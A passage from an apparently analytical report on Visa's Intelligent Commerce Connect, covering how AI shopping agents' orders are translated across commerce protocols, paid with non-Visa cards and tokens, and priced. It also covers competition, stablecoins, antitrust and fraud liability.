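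The credential is the hardest part because an ACP token works only with the payment provider that issued it, so Connect can't just rename a field. OpenAI's specification lists Stripe, Adyen and Braintree as providers, but not Visa's Cybersource. The list is probably out of date, since Worldpay also describes itself as an approved partner. To accept an ACP order, Connect would presumably have to act as the shop's payment provider and issue the token itself, or pass the token to the provider that issued it.

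For a UCP order, the shop would have to list a payment handler that Connect can process. Visa hasn't said which handlers those are. An order paid with Shop Pay might need a different route from one paid with Google Pay.

MPP doesn't fit in the table because it has no cart or address. Supporting it alongside ACP and UCP is more like adding a second service than translating a third format.

### What translation can lose

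Some losses would be minor. If an ACP order is for "Ana María López García", software has to guess where her first name ends. A wrong guess probably wouldn't prevent delivery, but it could stop the shop from matching her to an existing account.

Translation between protocols could lose more detail from refunds. In an example from UCP's documentation, a shop refunds a defective $265.50 suitcase, and the record includes the item and the reason. The ACP refund record contains only the amount and whether the money went back to the original payment method or became store credit. If Connect stored every refund in the simpler ACP form, a customer who returned one of three items might see the amount but not the item it was for. UCP's sample has no field for store credit, so translating an ACP refund into that form could lose that detail.

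A translator also has to handle orders that software can't finish. On Shopify's forum, a developer described a UCP checkout that did not complete and sent the buyer to the merchant's site (*Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*). The developer found nothing in the shops' profiles showing which ones would do this. The version of ACP that OpenAI documents has no status for this handover, although a shop can return an error if the customer needs to sign in or pass a 3-D Secure check. If Connect reported the handover as an ordinary failure, the shop would lose a sale that the customer could have finished in a browser.

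Checkout sessions can also expire. In the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Schema Reference*, a session lasts six hours unless the shop sets another limit. The documented ACP session has no expiry field, so an agent using a common format based on it could try to pay for a cart the shop has already closed.

Signatures are the most serious problem. Connect would break a signature by rewriting the signed part of an order, even if the meaning stayed the same. Connect could check the original signature and then send the shop a translated order, but the shop would be relying on Connect's report that the check succeeded. For an AP2 order, it would be better to pass on the original signed records with the translation, so the shop could produce them in a dispute. Visa's public documents don't show whether Connect does this.

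### Product catalogues and Agent Score

An agent has to find a pair of shoes before it can order them. On an ordinary product page, the size chart may be an image and the stock level may appear only after a click. An agent can search more reliably if the name, size, colour, price and availability are in labelled fields.

According to McKee, Visa uses Connect to convert a merchant's catalogue into a format suited to agents and link it to supported agent systems. In the launch release, Visa didn't name those systems, describe the format or say how often it updates the data.

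The protocols offer two ways to share a catalogue. In the ACP process that Worldpay describes, the shop sends a product feed to OpenAI, which can search its own copy. With UCP, an agent can send a search to the shop or look up a particular product. A feed is convenient for the AI platform, but it can go out of date. If the shoes cost $129 in this morning's feed and $139 now, the agent would recommend them at the old price. The customer would find out only at checkout, where the shop sets the final price under ACP.

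Converting a catalogue also can't supply facts the shop never recorded. If the shop lists shoes as "10.5" without saying whether that is a US or British size, Visa's software could guess or leave the field blank. A guess might get the shoes into more search results and then cause more returns. Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reports that tests by the company QAwerk found product data, checkout and refunds weren't ready for agents. Catalogue conversion addresses only the product data.

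Visa also rates merchants' websites with Agent Score, which it created with a company called New Generation. It tests whether agents can navigate a site, understand it and complete tasks there. A shop might learn, for example, that agents find the right shoes but can't open the size menu.

The score matters most for agents that use the website as a person would, because an agent that orders through ACP or UCP can skip most of the pages. In its announcement, Visa gave no scale, list of tasks or test results, and didn't say which agents do the testing. A site that works for one agent may fail with another, so a merchant would need those details to know what a good score means.

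### The protocols in late 2026

Checkout inside ChatGPT has changed the most. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Five weeks later, Visa listed ACP among the protocols Connect supports. Shopify's president said only about a dozen of the company's merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*, which also cites a report that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there.

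OpenAI turned to apps that merchants build for ChatGPT. These apps can take payments, but Forrester found that most merchants with apps seemed to send customers to their own sites to pay. Retail Insight Network reported that Shopify's merchants did the same, through a browser inside the ChatGPT app or a separate tab. ACP therefore lost its best-known use, although its creators released a new version in April. OpenAI's specification still describes checkout inside ChatGPT, so a merchant could easily build for a feature that no longer exists.

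On 13 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. In *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the customer reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. Only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use the Wallet. Every purchase needs approval, though OpenAI expects customers eventually to set limits and leave the buying to their agents.

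OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems, as long as their websites don't block agents. This suggests that an agent can pay through a shop's ordinary checkout, without an ACP session. If so, a merchant that wants orders from ChatGPT may gain more from a usable website and a bot filter that lets agents through than from ACP support.

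Support for UCP has been growing. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined its Tech Council in April 2026. On 15 October, Google launched a shared shopping cart in the United States that uses UCP. *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026) reports that customers can pay inside the cart or move to the shop's own site. Google extended direct checkout to Canada in November, according to *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (Osmundson, 2026).

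However, supporting UCP doesn't guarantee a merchant a place in Google's checkout. US merchants can choose among its options only after Google selects them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*. A company can also back the protocol without admitting agents. Amazon still stops them from buying on its own platform, according to Constantin.

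The protocols are also changing quickly. A new version of UCP came out on 8 April, the day Visa unveiled Connect, and another in August. The August version adds features for groceries and requires some businesses to update their software, according to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*. Shopify's storefronts already advertise support for the August version. If Visa keeps Connect up to date, merchants could avoid much of this work, which may be the best practical argument for a translation layer. But the launch release named the four protocols without their versions, so a merchant can't tell from it which agents' orders Connect can handle.

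## Non-Visa cards, other companies' token vaults and PCI compliance

After Connect reads an agent's order, it has to charge the customer's card. The card might be a Mastercard, and its number might be stored in another company's vault. Visa says Connect is "agnostic" in both cases, but the launch release doesn't include the details.

### Why each network needs its own connection

Visa already processes other networks' cards for ordinary purchases. It lists ten card brands that its processing service, Visa Platform Connect, accepts. They include Mastercard, American Express, Discover, JCB and national brands such as Egypt's Meeza.

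For an agent to make a purchase, somebody has to issue a token for the agent, verify the cardholder and register the agent. Visa can do all this for Visa cards because it runs the network, but it can't issue a Mastercard token. Visa therefore uses its own APIs for purchases on Visa cards and "other networks' APIs" for the rest. It has to build and maintain a separate link to each of those networks, and it probably needs each network's agreement too.

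### What Mastercard and American Express supply

Mastercard launched its programme, Agent Pay, on 29 April 2025 (Mastercard, 2025), a day before Visa launched Visa Intelligent Commerce. Its Agentic Tokens build on the tokens already used for contactless phone payments. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* explains that the company registers and verifies each agent before the agent may use these tokens. Developers can identify their agents with a tool called Agent Sign-Up, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Pushes Agentic Pay Global Ahead of Holiday Season*.

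Basis Theory connects agents to both networks, so its documentation shows how the two programmes differ in practice. On its older service, both programmes follow the same main steps. The customer enrols a card and approves an instruction with a spending limit, and the agent receives single-use card details.

Visa customers approve with a passkey. For a Mastercard, the software opens Mastercard's own page in a popup, both at enrolment and for each instruction, and Basis Theory then confirms the result from its server. A customer whose browser doesn't support passkeys couldn't complete the approval for a Visa card, but that wouldn't block a Mastercard. A developer who has built only Visa's approval screens would have to add Mastercard's.

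Mastercard wants agents to pay with a tokenised version of the customer's chosen card, which preserves their preferences and rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). This is a good reason for a product like Connect to support several networks. Otherwise, a customer who collects points on a Mastercard would have to forgo points on purchases made by an agent.

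American Express is also building for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Amex Turn B2B Payments Into a Living Control Layer* (2026) reports that the two companies are building spending rules, supplier checks and invoice data into business transactions. Since American Express already supports ChatGPT Wallet, which uses network tokens, it can probably supply the kind of token Connect would need. It's less clear how Connect would register an agent with American Express or get the cardholder's approval.

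### Following a Mastercard payment through Connect

Suppose the customer wants to pay for the $145.64 shoes with a Mastercard. Visa's documents cover the start and end of this payment better than the middle:

1. **Storing the card.** The business puts the card number in Visa's vault and gets an instrument identifier. This should work for a Mastercard, since Visa supplies pictures of Mastercard and American Express cards to help customers choose between their stored cards.
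2. **Enrolling it.** The agent asks to enrol the card. Cybersource describes this as enrolling "a payment card" and names no network. The request has a field for the provider of an existing token, but Visa's sample fills it with the initials of its own token service.
3. **Verifying the customer.** Visa documents only its own passkey window. The customer would presumably see Mastercard's page instead, as at Basis Theory.
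4. **Registering the limit.** The fields for the $150 limit would suit any card. Basis Theory gets the network's approval for each instruction, so Mastercard can evidently receive one. Visa doesn't say whether Connect would send it the limit or enforce the limit itself.
5. **Retrieving the credential.** Mastercard would have to issue the token and cryptogram, and Connect would pass them on.
6. **Paying.** The shop's processor sends the payment through Mastercard's network to the issuer, as for any other Mastercard purchase.
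7. **Confirming.** The agent reports the result to Connect. Basis Theory has no equivalent report for Mastercard, so Visa might keep this record without sending it on.

A Mastercard payment could succeed without steps 3 to 5 if Connect sent the stored card number through Mastercard's network. Visa could still truthfully say that agents can pay with non-Visa cards, but the customer would lose the protection of a token restricted to one agent, and Mastercard might not know that an agent had placed the order. Visa's reference to other networks' APIs suggests that it plans to do more than send the card number.

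Agent registration could also complicate the "one integration". Mastercard verifies agents before they can use its tokens, so Visa's approval alone presumably isn't enough. Connect might register the agent with Mastercard for the developer, but Visa hasn't promised this.

### Which cards work today

Visa's launch release, product page and developer guides don't name a non-Visa network that works with Connect for agents' purchases, or a country where one does. The product page, *Intelligent Commerce*, offers to enrol "leading payment card brands" and lists "Cross-Scheme Orchestration", which means handling payments across several card networks. McKee wrote in June that Visa presents Connect as able to reach multiple networks, but didn't list them either. Merchants therefore can't assume that any non-Visa card works with Connect yet.

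Basis Theory's list of eligible cards shows the kinds of limits that "subject to availability" could include. Its older service supports agents' purchases only on US cards. Basis Theory has confirmed that Visa consumer cards from Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Capital One are eligible. It rejects cards it can identify as prepaid, commercial, small-business or JP Morgan Chase cards. For Mastercard, the eligible issuers and card types depend on Mastercard's own programme.

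These limits don't necessarily apply to Connect. Visa includes prepaid cards among those eligible for Visa Intelligent Commerce, and has tested an agent's purchase in Germany. But the limits show that a service can support a network without supporting every card on it. A particular Mastercard would work only if Mastercard's programme covered the country, the bank and the type of card, and Visa had built the link.

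Mastercard makes a similar promise for Agent Connect, which offers payment with Mastercard's own and "other networks' payment cards" through one connection, beginning in the United States. Mastercard doesn't name those networks on the product page either.

### Why changing vaults is hard

Suppose a company runs an AI travel agent with 200,000 customers, and one vault provider stores all their cards. The company's own database contains only references to the cards, which another provider couldn't use. To switch providers, the company would need the old one to transfer the card numbers securely to the new one. Otherwise, it would have to ask all 200,000 customers to enter their cards again, and many wouldn't bother.

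A business that successfully transfers its card numbers still has setup work to do. Basis Theory is moving its customers from its older agent service to a new one, which can take the stored cards but not the old enrolments, verification results or spending instructions. The business has to set up each card again and create a new spending allowance, which the cardholder may have to approve. Basis Theory suggests using the new service for new activity while the old one finishes its existing work. Moving between competitors is unlikely to be easier than this move within one company.

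Network tokens are another obstacle because each one belongs to a particular token requestor. An agent company that joined Visa Intelligent Commerce under an enabler's requestor ID would probably need new tokens if it left the enabler. Leaving should be easier if the company has its own ID, but Visa then expects it to manage the tokens, passkeys and device binding itself.

### What support for outside vaults would require

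Visa hasn't explained how agent platforms would keep using their existing vaults with Connect, but there are two obvious ways to do it.

The outside vault could send Visa the card number, and Visa's vault would then create its own reference for the card. Basis Theory already lets its customers use stored cards with other payment services by forwarding requests through its system. Sharing the number this way is fairly simple, but both vaults would hold the card details, so thieves could steal them from either one.

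Alternatively, the outside provider could keep the card details and supply a network token, with a new cryptogram for each payment. The platform could then keep its existing arrangements. But Connect would have to work with each provider's system, and somebody would have to apply the agent's restrictions to a token that Visa's vault didn't request.

The 2025 pilot is closer to the first method, because Visa requires an instrument identifier from its own vault to enrol any card. Visa's vault can also store some outside tokens, including those from Apple Pay, Google Pay and Samsung Pay. This is a useful precedent, but those tokens come from consumers' digital wallets, not from competing vaults.

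It's also unclear which companies Visa means. In the US release, Visa promised support for "major token vault providers". *Visa Inc. Launches Intelligent Commerce Connect to Power AI-Driven Payments* (Wolfenden, 2026), which carries a regional version of the release, has "major network token providers" instead, and The Paypers also refers to network token providers. A vault provider stores card details, while a network token provider obtains tokens from the card networks. Some companies do both, but one that only stores card details would fit the first description and not the second.

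### The rules of Visa's own vault

When a business stores its cards with Visa, every token belongs to the vault's owner under the rules in the pilot guide, even if another business created it. The owner can let other merchant accounts create, read, change or delete tokens. If the owner removes an account, that account loses access to every token in the vault, including those it created.

If a merchant stores its customers' cards in a vault owned by a marketplace, the marketplace can remove the merchant's account in a dispute, and the merchant then loses access to those cards. Visa's standard setup for partners should help because it attaches the vault to the merchant's account, not the partner's. A merchant that joins through another company should still check who owns the vault before storing any cards.

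Visa can't currently merge vaults either, and tells businesses to choose the right one at the start. If the marketplace bought a competitor with its own Visa vault, it would have to keep both vaults or store one set of cards again.

A business with the right encryption keys can retrieve full card numbers from Visa's vault, so it isn't completely locked in to Visa. But the guide doesn't describe a bulk transfer to another provider. A business that retrieved the numbers itself would also have to protect them under PCI, which many businesses use a vault to avoid.

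### PCI compliance and routing for enablers

PCI, the card industry's security standard, includes rules on encryption, staff access and security testing, and businesses have to show regularly that they comply. The easiest way for a business to reduce this work is to keep card numbers out of its own systems. Basis Theory, for example, provides website card fields that send the number straight to its vault.

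On the direct route, the agent's company must provide a way to collect the customer's card number and security code. Visa tells the company to keep only the token afterwards, but any of its systems that handled the card number still fall under PCI.

An enabler that processes agents' purchases for hundreds of shops can have more of this work to do. In the launch release, Visa says it "can handle orchestration and PCI compliance" for enablers. Orchestration means coordinating the parts of a payment. For the shoes, Connect would recognise the card as a Mastercard, get the right token and send the payment to Mastercard's network, so the enabler wouldn't have to build a separate process for each network.

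The phrase "can handle" leaves it unclear whether this is included, optional or an extra charge, and the release doesn't specify who is responsible for which PCI duties. Most likely, Visa would store the card numbers and process them on its own systems, leaving the enabler with fewer systems to secure. Visa couldn't take over every duty, because a customer might type a card number into a chat with the agent, and the number could end up in the agent company's logs, which Visa doesn't control.

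The enabler also keeps some legal responsibility. Visa's *Token Management Service* sets conditions for resellers and partners that bring merchants onto the platform. A partner that does not meet these conditions is subject to the liability and indemnity terms in its contract with Visa.

The enabler also has to get a "portfolio" account from Visa and create accounts for its merchants under it. Visa lets the enabler use one encryption key for several merchants' payment data, so it doesn't need to manage a separate key for each. But a thief who obtained that key and access to the vault could expose payment data from all of those merchants.

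| Subject | Documented | Only announced | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Visa networks | Visa's processing service accepts nine other card brands for ordinary payments | Agents can pay with non-Visa cards, "subject to availability" | Which networks work with Connect, and in which countries |
| Mastercard | Agent Pay has tokens and agent registration; Basis Theory uses it for US cards with spending limits | No specific link with Connect | Who would enforce the limit, and whether agents must register separately |
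| American Express | It helped build ChatGPT Wallet, which uses network tokens | No specific link with Connect | How Connect would register agents and get the cardholder's approval |
| Outside vaults | The 2025 pilot requires a reference from Visa's own vault | Connect works with "major" providers | Which providers, and whether Visa keeps a copy of the card |
| Visa's own vault | The owner holds the tokens and can remove access; Visa can't merge vaults | No change to these rules | Whether Visa will transfer cards to another provider in bulk |
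| PCI compliance | Partners must meet Visa's conditions or face liability under their contracts | Visa "can handle" compliance for enablers | Which duties stay with the enabler, and the price |
| Payment routing | Visa's processing service handles ordinary payments on ten card brands | Visa "can handle" orchestration for enablers | How Connect obtains other networks' tokens for agents |

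## Why Visa carries rivals' cards and protocols, and who competes with it

Visa earns money from payments on its own network and from services it sells to banks and merchants. Many of those services also work with other companies' cards, so it can make sense for Visa to help a customer pay with a Mastercard.

### How Visa earns money from a payment

Visa doesn't issue cards or lend to cardholders. According to Visa's *Fiscal 2025 Annual Report*, the banks on the two sides of a payment each take a share of the price. Suppose the customer buys the $145.64 shoes, the issuer takes 1.8% and the shop pays 2.5% in total (both rates are made up).

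- The issuer keeps $2.62, called interchange, and pays the acquirer $143.02.
- The acquirer keeps another $1.02 and pays the shop $142.00.

Visa sets default interchange rates but doesn't receive the interchange. It charges the issuer and the acquirer its own fees, which it sets separately. Service revenue comes from clients' use of Visa's payment services, and Visa's finance chief, Christopher Suh, compares its growth with the value of payments. Data processing revenue comes from authorising, clearing and settling payments and many related services, and Suh compares its growth with the number of transactions. Visa also charges for cross-border payments, currency conversion, consulting and the use of its brand. It pays some of its income back to banks, sellers and other partners as incentives.

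What Visa earns depends on the card and on the network that processes the payment:

| Payment | What Visa may earn |
|---|---|
| Visa card, processed by Visa | Service, data processing, international and other revenue |
| Visa card, processed by another network | Service revenue only |
| Another network's card, sent through Visa's gateway | Data processing revenue for the services the client uses |

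Other networks processed about 71 billion of the 329 billion Visa-branded transactions in fiscal 2025. Visa's reason for offering to carry rivals' cards is in the last row of the table. Visa earns nothing when a customer pays with a Mastercard through another company's software, but it can at least charge for its services if the payment goes through Connect.

### A growing services business

Visa calls these extra products value-added services. In the quarter to June 2026 they brought in $3.8 billion, up 34% excluding the effect of exchange rates. That was almost a third of Visa's net revenue of $11.6 billion.

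This growth isn't evidence that agents are making money for Visa. Suh attributed it mainly to underlying business (including marketing work around the football World Cup), pricing, and the purchase of the Argentine card processor Prisma. The category also includes airport lounge access and consulting. Excluding advisory and marketing, Visa's services still grew by more than 20% in each of the previous four quarters.

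Visa's total revenue rose 13% to $12.14 billion in the following quarter, according to Morningstar's *Visa Reports Higher 4Q Profit on Payment Volumes, Transactions Growth* (2026). Kearing (2026) reports in *Visa’s Services Grow Over 20% as Company Pushes Beyond Payments* that Visa launched more than 350 products, features and services during the year. Connect is therefore a small part of Visa's catalogue.

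Agents could still increase demand for Visa's services. At an investor event in March, Visa's product and strategy chief, Jack Forestell, said that clients buy more services with digital payments because those payments are riskier and more complicated (Visa, *Wolfe Research FinTech Forum*, 2026). An agent's purchase adds further complications. When an agent buys a pair of shoes, Visa could supply the token, the passkey check, the spending control and a fraud score, as well as process the payment.

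### Connect as an extension of Cybersource

Visa was selling software for other networks' cards long before it had a product for agents. Its subsidiaries Cybersource and Authorize.net connect merchants to payment processors. In its annual report, Visa describes its token vault as a single point of access to the major card networks. It also sells a tool for resolving disputes on any network. Visa says one aim of its services business is to "enable all payments", including those on other card networks.

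Unified Checkout, which Cybersource launched globally in March 2026, takes the same approach for human shoppers. Visa hosts a checkout that handles several types of payment, so merchants don't have to rebuild theirs whenever payment habits change. Visa says more than 4,500 sellers and acquirers had enabled it by July. Connect offers merchants a similar arrangement for agent payments, in which they maintain one connection and Visa keeps up with the changes.

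It's unclear what Connect costs merchants. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, gave no price when he described it to investors in April, and McKee's report doesn't include one either. A merchant would need a quote from Visa or from the acquirer that resells Connect. The fee might be monthly, per transaction or part of a larger Cybersource contract. A shop with ten agent orders a month would probably prefer to pay per order.

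### Why openness suits Visa

A month before the launch, Forestell told investors that he didn't know which standards would win for agents' use of the web or for shopping. Connect is a sensible response to that uncertainty because it lets Visa process orders made through either the Agentic Commerce Protocol or Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. If Visa had backed only the first and merchants had moved to the second, it would have had to start again.

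Merchants face the same uncertainty but have less money to deal with it. A small shoe shop can't build for several protocols and then drop the ones that fail, so it has good reason to pay someone else to keep up with them. McKee cites a survey by 451 Research, the S&P Global business that published the report, in which 68% of merchants believed agents could start at least a tenth of their online transactions within three years. This expectation helps explain why merchants might prepare before many orders arrive.

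Supporting other networks' cards also protects Visa's existing software business. If Connect accepted only Visa cards, merchants would need a second product for other cards. That product would probably handle Visa cards too, so merchants could then drop Connect. Visa would still collect its network fees but would lose those merchants as software customers.

Visa is less flexible about the payment itself than about the parts of a purchase where it has no established business to defend. Forestell said that companies using Visa's platform will have to follow its payment standards, which he expects to work inside other companies' standards for shopping. In Visa's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), McInerney said Visa had played a critical role in developing the card specification for the Machine Payments Protocol, one of the protocols it now supports.

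Another, simpler motive is that Visa expects agents to make more payments. Forestell said Visa's average transaction had fallen from around $55 in 2015 to around $45, while the number of transactions had tripled to 300 billion. He expects agents to split purchases further. An agent might buy shoes, socks and a water bottle from three shops to get the best price on each, whereas a person would have bought them all from one. Visa would then process three payments instead of one, even though the customer spends no more. Merchants may be less pleased, since many pay their acquirer a fixed fee per payment on top of a percentage.

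### Three weaknesses in the plan

McKee believes Visa is "uniquely positioned" to connect the different parts of agent commerce. Visa licensed the reprint, so the report's criticisms are more informative than its praise.

Connect would be worth less if nearly every agent used the Universal Commerce Protocol, because a merchant could then build for that protocol alone. This is a real possibility, since support for the protocol is growing and Instant Checkout has been removed from ChatGPT. Visa could probably still sell Connect, because the merchant would still need tokens from several card networks, secure storage for card details and somebody to keep up with new versions of the protocol.

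Merchants may also distrust a card network that wants more influence over how they sell. They have been fighting Visa and Mastercard over fees for about two decades. On 10 June 2026 a US judge gave preliminary approval to a revised $38 billion settlement with merchants who said the networks charged too much to process credit card payments (BNN Bloomberg, *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval*, 2026). Retail lobbyists attacked the settlement within hours (Adams, *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants*, 2026).

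Merchants may still buy Connect despite that history, since many already use Cybersource while objecting to Visa's fees. But the history gives them a reason to check how easily they could leave, especially if Visa also stores their customers' cards. McKee considers it a strength that Connect is designed to let merchants keep their customer data and their relationship with the shopper.

The third problem is with acquirers, which sell Visa's services to merchants and also sell their own. If a large retailer gets Connect directly from Visa, its acquirer could lose income from fraud checks, token storage or payment software. The acquirer wouldn't lose the whole account, because acquirers sign up merchants and set their charges for card acceptance, and Visa does neither. Visa also lets acquirers resell Connect under their own names, which appeals to small acquirers that couldn't build such a product,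 though a large one might worry about making its merchants dependent on Visa's software.

McKee adds that Visa still has to prove that merchants want Connect and that it pays for itself. This may matter more than any of the three, because a merchant with almost no orders from agents gains little from even a good connection.

### Competitors that are also partners

Mastercard has the strategy closest to Visa's and also promises to carry other networks' cards. Each company wants merchants to go through it to reach the other's cards. In McKee's view, the major networks, including American Express, are competing to control identity, permission and payment credentials for agents, as well as card acceptance.

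The networks offer such similar services that a merchant may choose between them on price, countries covered and existing contracts. A merchant that already uses Cybersource would probably start with Connect. Merchants have little reason to pay for both, provided that each network does carry the other's cards.

Stripe is both a partner of Visa and a possible rival. It helped create two of the protocols that Connect supports, and it sells payment software directly to merchants. McKee sees it moving towards the coordinating role that Visa wants. But Forestell said Stripe was embedding Visa Intelligent Commerce in its processes. A merchant that uses Stripe could therefore accept agents' payments with Visa tokens without buying Connect. Visa would still earn network fees on those payments, but the merchant would remain Stripe's customer.

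PayPal has accounts with both shoppers and merchants, so it can offer agents a wallet and merchants a checkout. In October 2025 it said its wallet would work in ChatGPT and announced a service to make merchants' products visible to AI platforms, which overlaps with Connect's catalogue feature. PayPal's customers can pay from a bank account or a stored balance, which could take payments away from cards. They can also pay with a Visa card through PayPal, so Visa still handles some PayPal purchases.

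The AI companies have an advantage no payment company can match: they run the agent the customer talks to, so they can decide which payment methods the customer sees and which comes first. McKee warns that OpenAI and Perplexity could become more directly involved in transactions over time. So far, the largest AI companies have mostly chosen to work with the card networks. In July, McInerney announced partnerships with OpenAI and Meta. The Meta partnership lets people pay with Visa tokens on Facebook and Instagram.

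These partnerships are good for Visa's network but not necessarily for Connect. If most agents pay as ChatGPT Wallet does, through merchants' existing systems, Visa will process many of their payments, but merchants will have less need for a product that translates between protocols.

Startups such as Skyfire also offer payments and identity for agents. McKee argues that they lack Visa's trustworthiness. They could still do well with developers who want to try something quickly and have no contract with a bank or card network.

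### Will agents prefer stablecoins or bank transfers?

All these strategies assume that agents will mostly pay by card, but cards may be too expensive for very small purchases. If a report on running shoes costs five cents, even a small fixed card fee could exceed the price. Stablecoins can move between software accounts at any hour, and bank transfers avoid interchange. An agent has no loyalty to a familiar brand, so it might choose whichever method costs least.

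Forestell replied that the buyer will still choose how to pay. Sellers compete hard for online customers and usually have to accept the payment method the customer wants. A customer who earns card rewards would soon replace an agent that ignored those rewards. Cards also work at more than 175 million merchant locations, far more than accept stablecoins directly.

McInerney named other advantages of card payments in April. The issuer has already checked the cardholder's identity, and the customer has some protection if a purchase goes wrong. Visa says card payments are more private than most stablecoin payments. A business can also manage its money in total instead of funding millions of tiny payments one by one.

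Forestell said Visa can change its prices for small payments, as it did for public transport, vending machines and parking. It could also combine payments, since a website owed a fraction of a cent for each of thousands of requests may prefer to receive a few dollars every few minutes. This is technically reasonable, but he gave no prices, so developers can't yet compare the cost with that of using a stablecoin.

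Visa's reply is convincing for ordinary shopping today, when a person chooses the card and wants protection if the shoes never arrive. It is weaker when the agent chooses. Suppose a shop offers 2% off the $145.64 shoes for a bank transfer, and the customer's card pays 1% in rewards. The transfer saves $2.91, while the card earns $1.46. If the customer had told the agent to find the lowest price, it would pick the transfer. The customer might regret losing the card's protection, but only if they needed it. An agent could make this comparison at every checkout, which few people would do.

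Payments between machines are also more open to competition. Two of a card's main attractions are rewards and the ability to dispute a charge, and neither matters much when an agent is buying a five-cent report.

Visa is preparing for this outcome as well. Forestell described stablecoins as a way to move money between institutions, with cards remaining the way people spend it. Visa lets banks settle their totals with it in stablecoins, and in April these settlements were running at $7 billion a year. That rate had risen more than 50% in a quarter, but it amounts to about 0.05% of the almost $13 trillion that Visa settled the year before. Visa also supports more than 160 programmes for cards that draw on stablecoins. McInerney calls the strategy "multi-coin, multi-chain", meaning that Visa intends to work with several currencies and the different networks that record them.

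Visa has made a similar bet on bank transfers. It owns Tink, which connects apps to bank accounts, and in fiscal 2025 it launched a service for paying directly from British bank accounts, with rules and a way to resolve disputes. If agents move away from cards, Visa could sell services around the payments that replace them, although it would probably earn less from each one than from a card payment on its own network.

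### Common standards

EMVCo, which the major card networks jointly own, could make Connect less distinctive by setting a common standard for agents' payments. As of June 2026, it was "largely absent" from public work on the subject, according to McKee. He expects pressure for a common standard to grow if agents make a meaningful share of purchases.

Visa's experience with network tokens suggests that it could tolerate this, since it has built a large token business on a standard it shares with competitors. A standard for agents would reduce the need for translation, but merchants would still have to buy or build software that follows it. As a part-owner of EMVCo with a product already in testing, Visa would also be well placed to influence the standard.

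The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, is responsible for the standard behind passkeys, which doesn't define what an agent may buy or how a shop should recognise it. A shared format for the customer's instruction would be especially useful, because Visa and the Agent Payments Protocol include different information in their mandates. A standard for the signatures that identify automated visitors is further along, since the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted a draft.

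A common instruction format would help merchants more than another promise of compatibility. A shop could keep one kind of record for disputed orders, whichever network the customer used, and could still interpret its old records after moving from Connect to a competitor.

### The US antitrust case

The US Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024 over its debit card business. The department alleges that Visa's contracts penalise merchants and banks that send debit payments over other networks, and that Visa paid potential competitors to become partners instead. Visa denies breaking the law. This case is separate from the merchants' settlement over credit card fees.

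Investors also sued Visa, accusing it of hiding the same debit practices. A California judge dismissed their suit again in June 2026 because they hadn't shown that the alleged omissions caused their losses, according to Law360's *Visa Beats Securities Class Action, For Good*. That decision doesn't settle whether the practices were legal.

The debit case matters for Connect because of routing. US debit cards must work on at least two unrelated networks, so a merchant can often send a payment over the cheaper one. If that network isn't Visa's, Visa may earn only service revenue on its own card. Tokens complicate the merchant's choice because, if Visa issued the token, a competing network may need Visa to turn it back into a card number before the issuer can approve the payment.

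In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission accused Mastercard of refusing to convert tokens for competing debit networks when customers paid online from a digital wallet. Mastercard agreed to an order that requires it to supply the account information those networks need.

Agents could make the issue much larger, because Visa wants every agent to pay with a token. Nawrocki says Connect sends each payment through "the relevant network", but a US debit card can have two networks. Merchants that accept many debit payments should therefore ask whether they can choose the network for an agent's purchase, and whether they would lose the token's restrictions or pay more for Connect if they chose a competitor.

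The allegation that Visa turned competitors into partners is also relevant to its deals with AI companies, although the 2024 complaint predates them. A partnership that gives ChatGPT's users a safer way to pay is ordinary business. Regulators would have more reason for concern if Visa paid an AI company to favour Visa cards or stop developing another way to pay.

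## Fraud, mistaken purchases and who bears the loss

Part of Visa's case for cards over stablecoins is that a cardholder can dispute a charge, and someone else may then bear the loss. Who pays depends on how the purchase went wrong. A thief may use a stolen credential, a fake agent may pose as a real one, a web page may mislead a real agent, or a real agent may misunderstand its user. In the running-shoe example, the customer has set a $150 limit and the order comes to $145.64.

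### A thief uses a stolen credential

If a thief copies a payment credential from an agent's logs, they should be able to get at most $145.64 worth of goods from the shoe shop, because Visa intends each credential to work only for one agent, one amount and one shop. That limit depends on Visa or the issuer checking those restrictions when the payment arrives.

A thief who enrols someone else's card can do far more damage, because he writes the purchase instruction and so sets the spending limit himself. Only the card's credit limit and the issuer's fraud checks then cap the loss.

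On 10 June 2026, Visa announced an AI model intended to improve those checks, the Large Transaction Model, which it trained on billions of transactions. Visa wants the model to catch more fraud while declining fewer genuine payments. These aims normally conflict, since a bank that blocks every unusual payment stops more thieves but also turns away customers who are travelling. A model that has learned from more payments could be better at telling thieves from genuine customers. Visa gave no error rates, though, and no results for purchases by agents, which are probably a tiny part of the training data.

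### A false agent poses as a real one

An impostor without a registered key can't produce a valid agent signature, so a shop that requires signatures will refuse it. A shop that also admits unsigned visitors may let it in, but it still needs a way to pay. If it has a stolen card number, no purchase instruction limits what it can spend.

Customers are more exposed than shops. A fake shopping assistant can ask a customer for their card number and get it before any shop has checked a signature. The $150 limit doesn't help, because the fake assistant never registers it with Visa. Visa describes its directory of verified agents as a tool for merchants and agents, and its announcement doesn't mention a way for customers to look up an agent.

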